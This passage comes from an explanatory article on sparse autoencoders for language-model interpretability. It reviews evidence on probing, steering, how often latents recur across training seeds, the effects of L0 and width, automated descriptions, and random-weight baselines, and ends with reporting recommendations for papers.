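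The study's most favorable case for SAEs also comes from a single dictionary. One latent in the SAE with 1 million latents seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar data set. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of the labels wrong. On the mislabeled sentences, this latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But on the whole test set, all three were about equally accurate, and logistic regression could also reveal the labeling problem.

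The choice of baseline had a larger effect than the choice of SAE. Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes outperformed probes that use only the last token 19.6% of the time. When they added a baseline that also combines information from all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

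### Steering and the low-L0 explanation

Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations. Kantamneni and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others, as evidence that sparse autoencoders are not competitive for steering. In AxBench, even simple baselines outperformed them.

A low L0 could be part of the reason. If a latent mixes several features, pushing activations along its direction changes several concepts at once. Karvonen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation are best at an L0 above 400. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which makes it harder to change one without the others.

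RAVEL is the closest of the benchmark's tests to steering, because it changes what the model writes. SAEs with a high L0 score better on it, which partly supports the explanation. But RAVEL swaps a learned combination of latents, whereas steering usually pushes along one direction. It also compares SAEs with one another, so a better score at high L0 doesn't mean the SAE would beat a simple steering method. A direct test would steer the same model with SAEs at several L0 values, up to 400 or more, and compare each with the same baselines.

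### Many latents do not recur with another seed

The seed determines the random weights from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

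Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%.

Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other runs, only about 1% would have none. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, with some appearing in nearly every run and others in almost none.

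Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature. Failing to find a latent in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

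The overlap in latents between seeds fell as the dictionary got wider and as $k$ rose, and it increased with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, had found more than 90% of latents in common. The older conclusion that SAEs are stable across seeds therefore doesn't apply to wide TopK SAEs.

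Training can also be stable across seeds even when the resulting dictionaries differ. Braun and colleagues reported that their runs were robust to a change of seed at several sparsity levels and in three layers, but their SAEs trained only to match the model's output learned quite different latents from different seeds.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If two of these SAEs have similar latents, for instance in neighboring layers, the shared seed may be partly why. Users also cannot tell from the collection alone which latents would still appear with a different seed.

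### What the unstable latents represent

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) covered several models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE types, and estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

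Unstable latents aren't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found in synthetic data that SAEs trained with different seeds could recover the same small subspace but divide it into different latents. Two sets of four perpendicular directions can span the same space even though no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, two SAEs that learned these sets would share none of those latents, although both sets cover the same part of the activation.

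Changing the seed may invalidate a published interpretation of one rare latent without affecting a finding about how much an SAE captures in total.

### How L0 and width affect agreement between seeds

In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues report a comparison that varies width, L0 and seed together. It covers GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, all with 768-dimensional activations. For each model they trained six established types of SAE with 4, 8 and 16 latents per dimension and L0 values of about 32, 64 and 128, using three seeds for each combination.

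The table gives the average cosine between matched dictionary directions for some of these SAEs. In synthetic tests where the SAEs recovered almost nothing, this average was about 0.15.

| Model and SAE type | 3,072 latents, L0 32 | L0 64 | L0 128 | 12,288 latents, L0 32 | L0 64 | L0 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, L1 penalty | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 small, TopK | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
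| GPT-2 small, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| CLIP, L1 penalty | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, TopK | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

For TopK on GPT-2 small, agreement falls as L0 rises, as Paulo and Belrose had found. But in the wide dictionaries with an L1 penalty, agreement rises with L0 on both models. The advantage of the L1 penalty over TopK holds for most settings on GPT-2 small but only for some on CLIP. The score was 0.42 because, on average, about 7,200 of the 12,288 latents in those SAEs were dead.

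Matryoshka SAEs led SAEBench but had the lowest average agreement of the six types across the four models, at 0.53 compared with 0.73 for TopK. A type of SAE can therefore separate concepts well and still produce a different dictionary each time it is trained.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary. In synthetic data, agreement and correct recovery had a correlation of 0.90 across methods and data sets, but there were clear exceptions. In one data set with 9,216 features, some far more common than others, SAEs that used matching pursuit had an agreement of 0.61 with one another but a similarity of only 0.19 to the true features. They also had many nearly identical latents, which Choi and colleagues show can inflate the agreement score.

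Another reason that choosing L0 by agreement between seeds could be misleading is that a low L0 may push every run towards the same mixed latents, while a high L0 lets different runs learn different dictionaries. The high agreement between TopK SAEs at an L0 of 32 on GPT-2 small is therefore no evidence that 32 is the right value.

Average probing scores hardly changed between seeds. Choi and colleagues ran the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues on TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 128. The best single latent scored 0.75 on average, and the standard deviation across three seeds rounded to zero, even though directions matched between seeds had an average cosine of only 0.69. A paper can therefore reasonably rely on one seed if it reports an average over many concepts, but not if it interprets a particular latent.

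Choi and colleagues also propose ConSDL, a method that replaces the encoder with a search for the best combination of latents for each activation vector. It raised average agreement to 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 of the best established type, and made the activations of matched latents much more similar across seeds. However, it takes more compute, and although its latents were more reproducible, its probing scores on the two language models were no better than those of the best ordinary SAEs.

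### What a description can miss

In SAEBench, automated interpretability scores generally rose with width and were often higher at low L0, the same conditions in which absorption is worst. The scores can be high despite absorption because the test compares passages on which the latent fires with random ones. If a latent for words starting with S never fires on "short", its description still fits the passages on which it does fire, and the missing word is likely to affect the result for only a few of the random passages.

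Such a test poorly measures sensitivity, meaning how reliably a latent fires when its described concept is present. For example, the "living room" latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", is accurate for English text but omits that the latent doesn't fire on French. A wide SAE with a low L0 can therefore have better descriptions even though its latents miss more instances of the concepts described.

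Descriptions can also be wrong for latents that work well. One latent in the same SAE identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues found the mismatch because they could check the latent against labeled examples of the concept.

### Language models with random weights

High automated interpretability scores could reflect the text or the network's design instead of anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

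They trained TopK SAEs on each model and on several versions of it that had learned little or nothing. One version had the weights from before training. In another, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix. A third kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomized the rest. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so the same token never had the same representation twice.

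A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to predict whether each latent fired on highlighted tokens. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and randomized models also often had similar reconstruction measures. In the smallest models, the randomized versions got lower description scores than the trained ones.

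Latents from trained and randomized models scored similarly but responded to different things. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models most latents responded to one or a few tokens, and this didn't change with depth. Such latents are easy to describe, but they can arise in random layers, which can preserve a word's identity without computing anything useful about it.

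The result held over a wide range of widths but a narrow range of L0. Most of the SAEs had 64 latents per dimension and $k=32$. The researchers also tried 16 to 128 latents per dimension on Pythia-160M, with $k$ at 16 and 32, and additional SAEs trained on ten times as much text gave similar results. All of these L0 values are low by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard, so the experiments don't show whether the scores would separate trained from random models at an L0 of 200.

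In response to this work, Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on SAEs from a trained and a randomly initialized Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher on most measures, but not on targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues urge caution because the benchmark is meant to compare SAEs on the same model. For instance, a classifier that starts with low accuracy on the random model has less accuracy to lose, which distorts the perturbation score.

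High description scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. But the spread over tokens and most SAEBench measures do differ between trained and random-weight models, so the random-weight results don't show that SAEs on trained models find nothing.

### What a paper should report

Every paper that uses an SAE should give its type, its width, the number of latents still alive and the amount of training text. It should also give the L0 measured on the text in the study, which can differ from the published value or from $k$. Beyond this, the necessary checks depend on the claim:

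| Claim | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| One SAE type is better than another | Scores for both at several L0 values and at least two widths |
| SAEs do or don't help with a task | The same range of settings, with the SAE chosen on validation data, and equally well-tuned baselines |
| The model has, or lacks, a latent for a concept | The number of runs with different seeds that contain it, and the rule for matching latents |
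| The latents are interpretable | Scores for the same model with random weights, and the spread of each latent's activity over tokens |
| A latent detects a concept | The share of labeled cases on which it fails to fire, including unusual ones |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend evaluating new methods by training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines, because many scores depend strongly on L0. Their results suggest also testing above 200, where Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead. Heap and colleagues want comparisons with randomized models to become routine.

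These checks cost little on small models. Testing every combination of three L0 values, two widths and two seeds takes 12 training runs, which would cost about $18 at Bloom's rate for GPT-2 small. For a larger model such as Gemma 2 9B, researchers can download SAEs with other L0 values and widths, but testing another seed requires training a new SAE.
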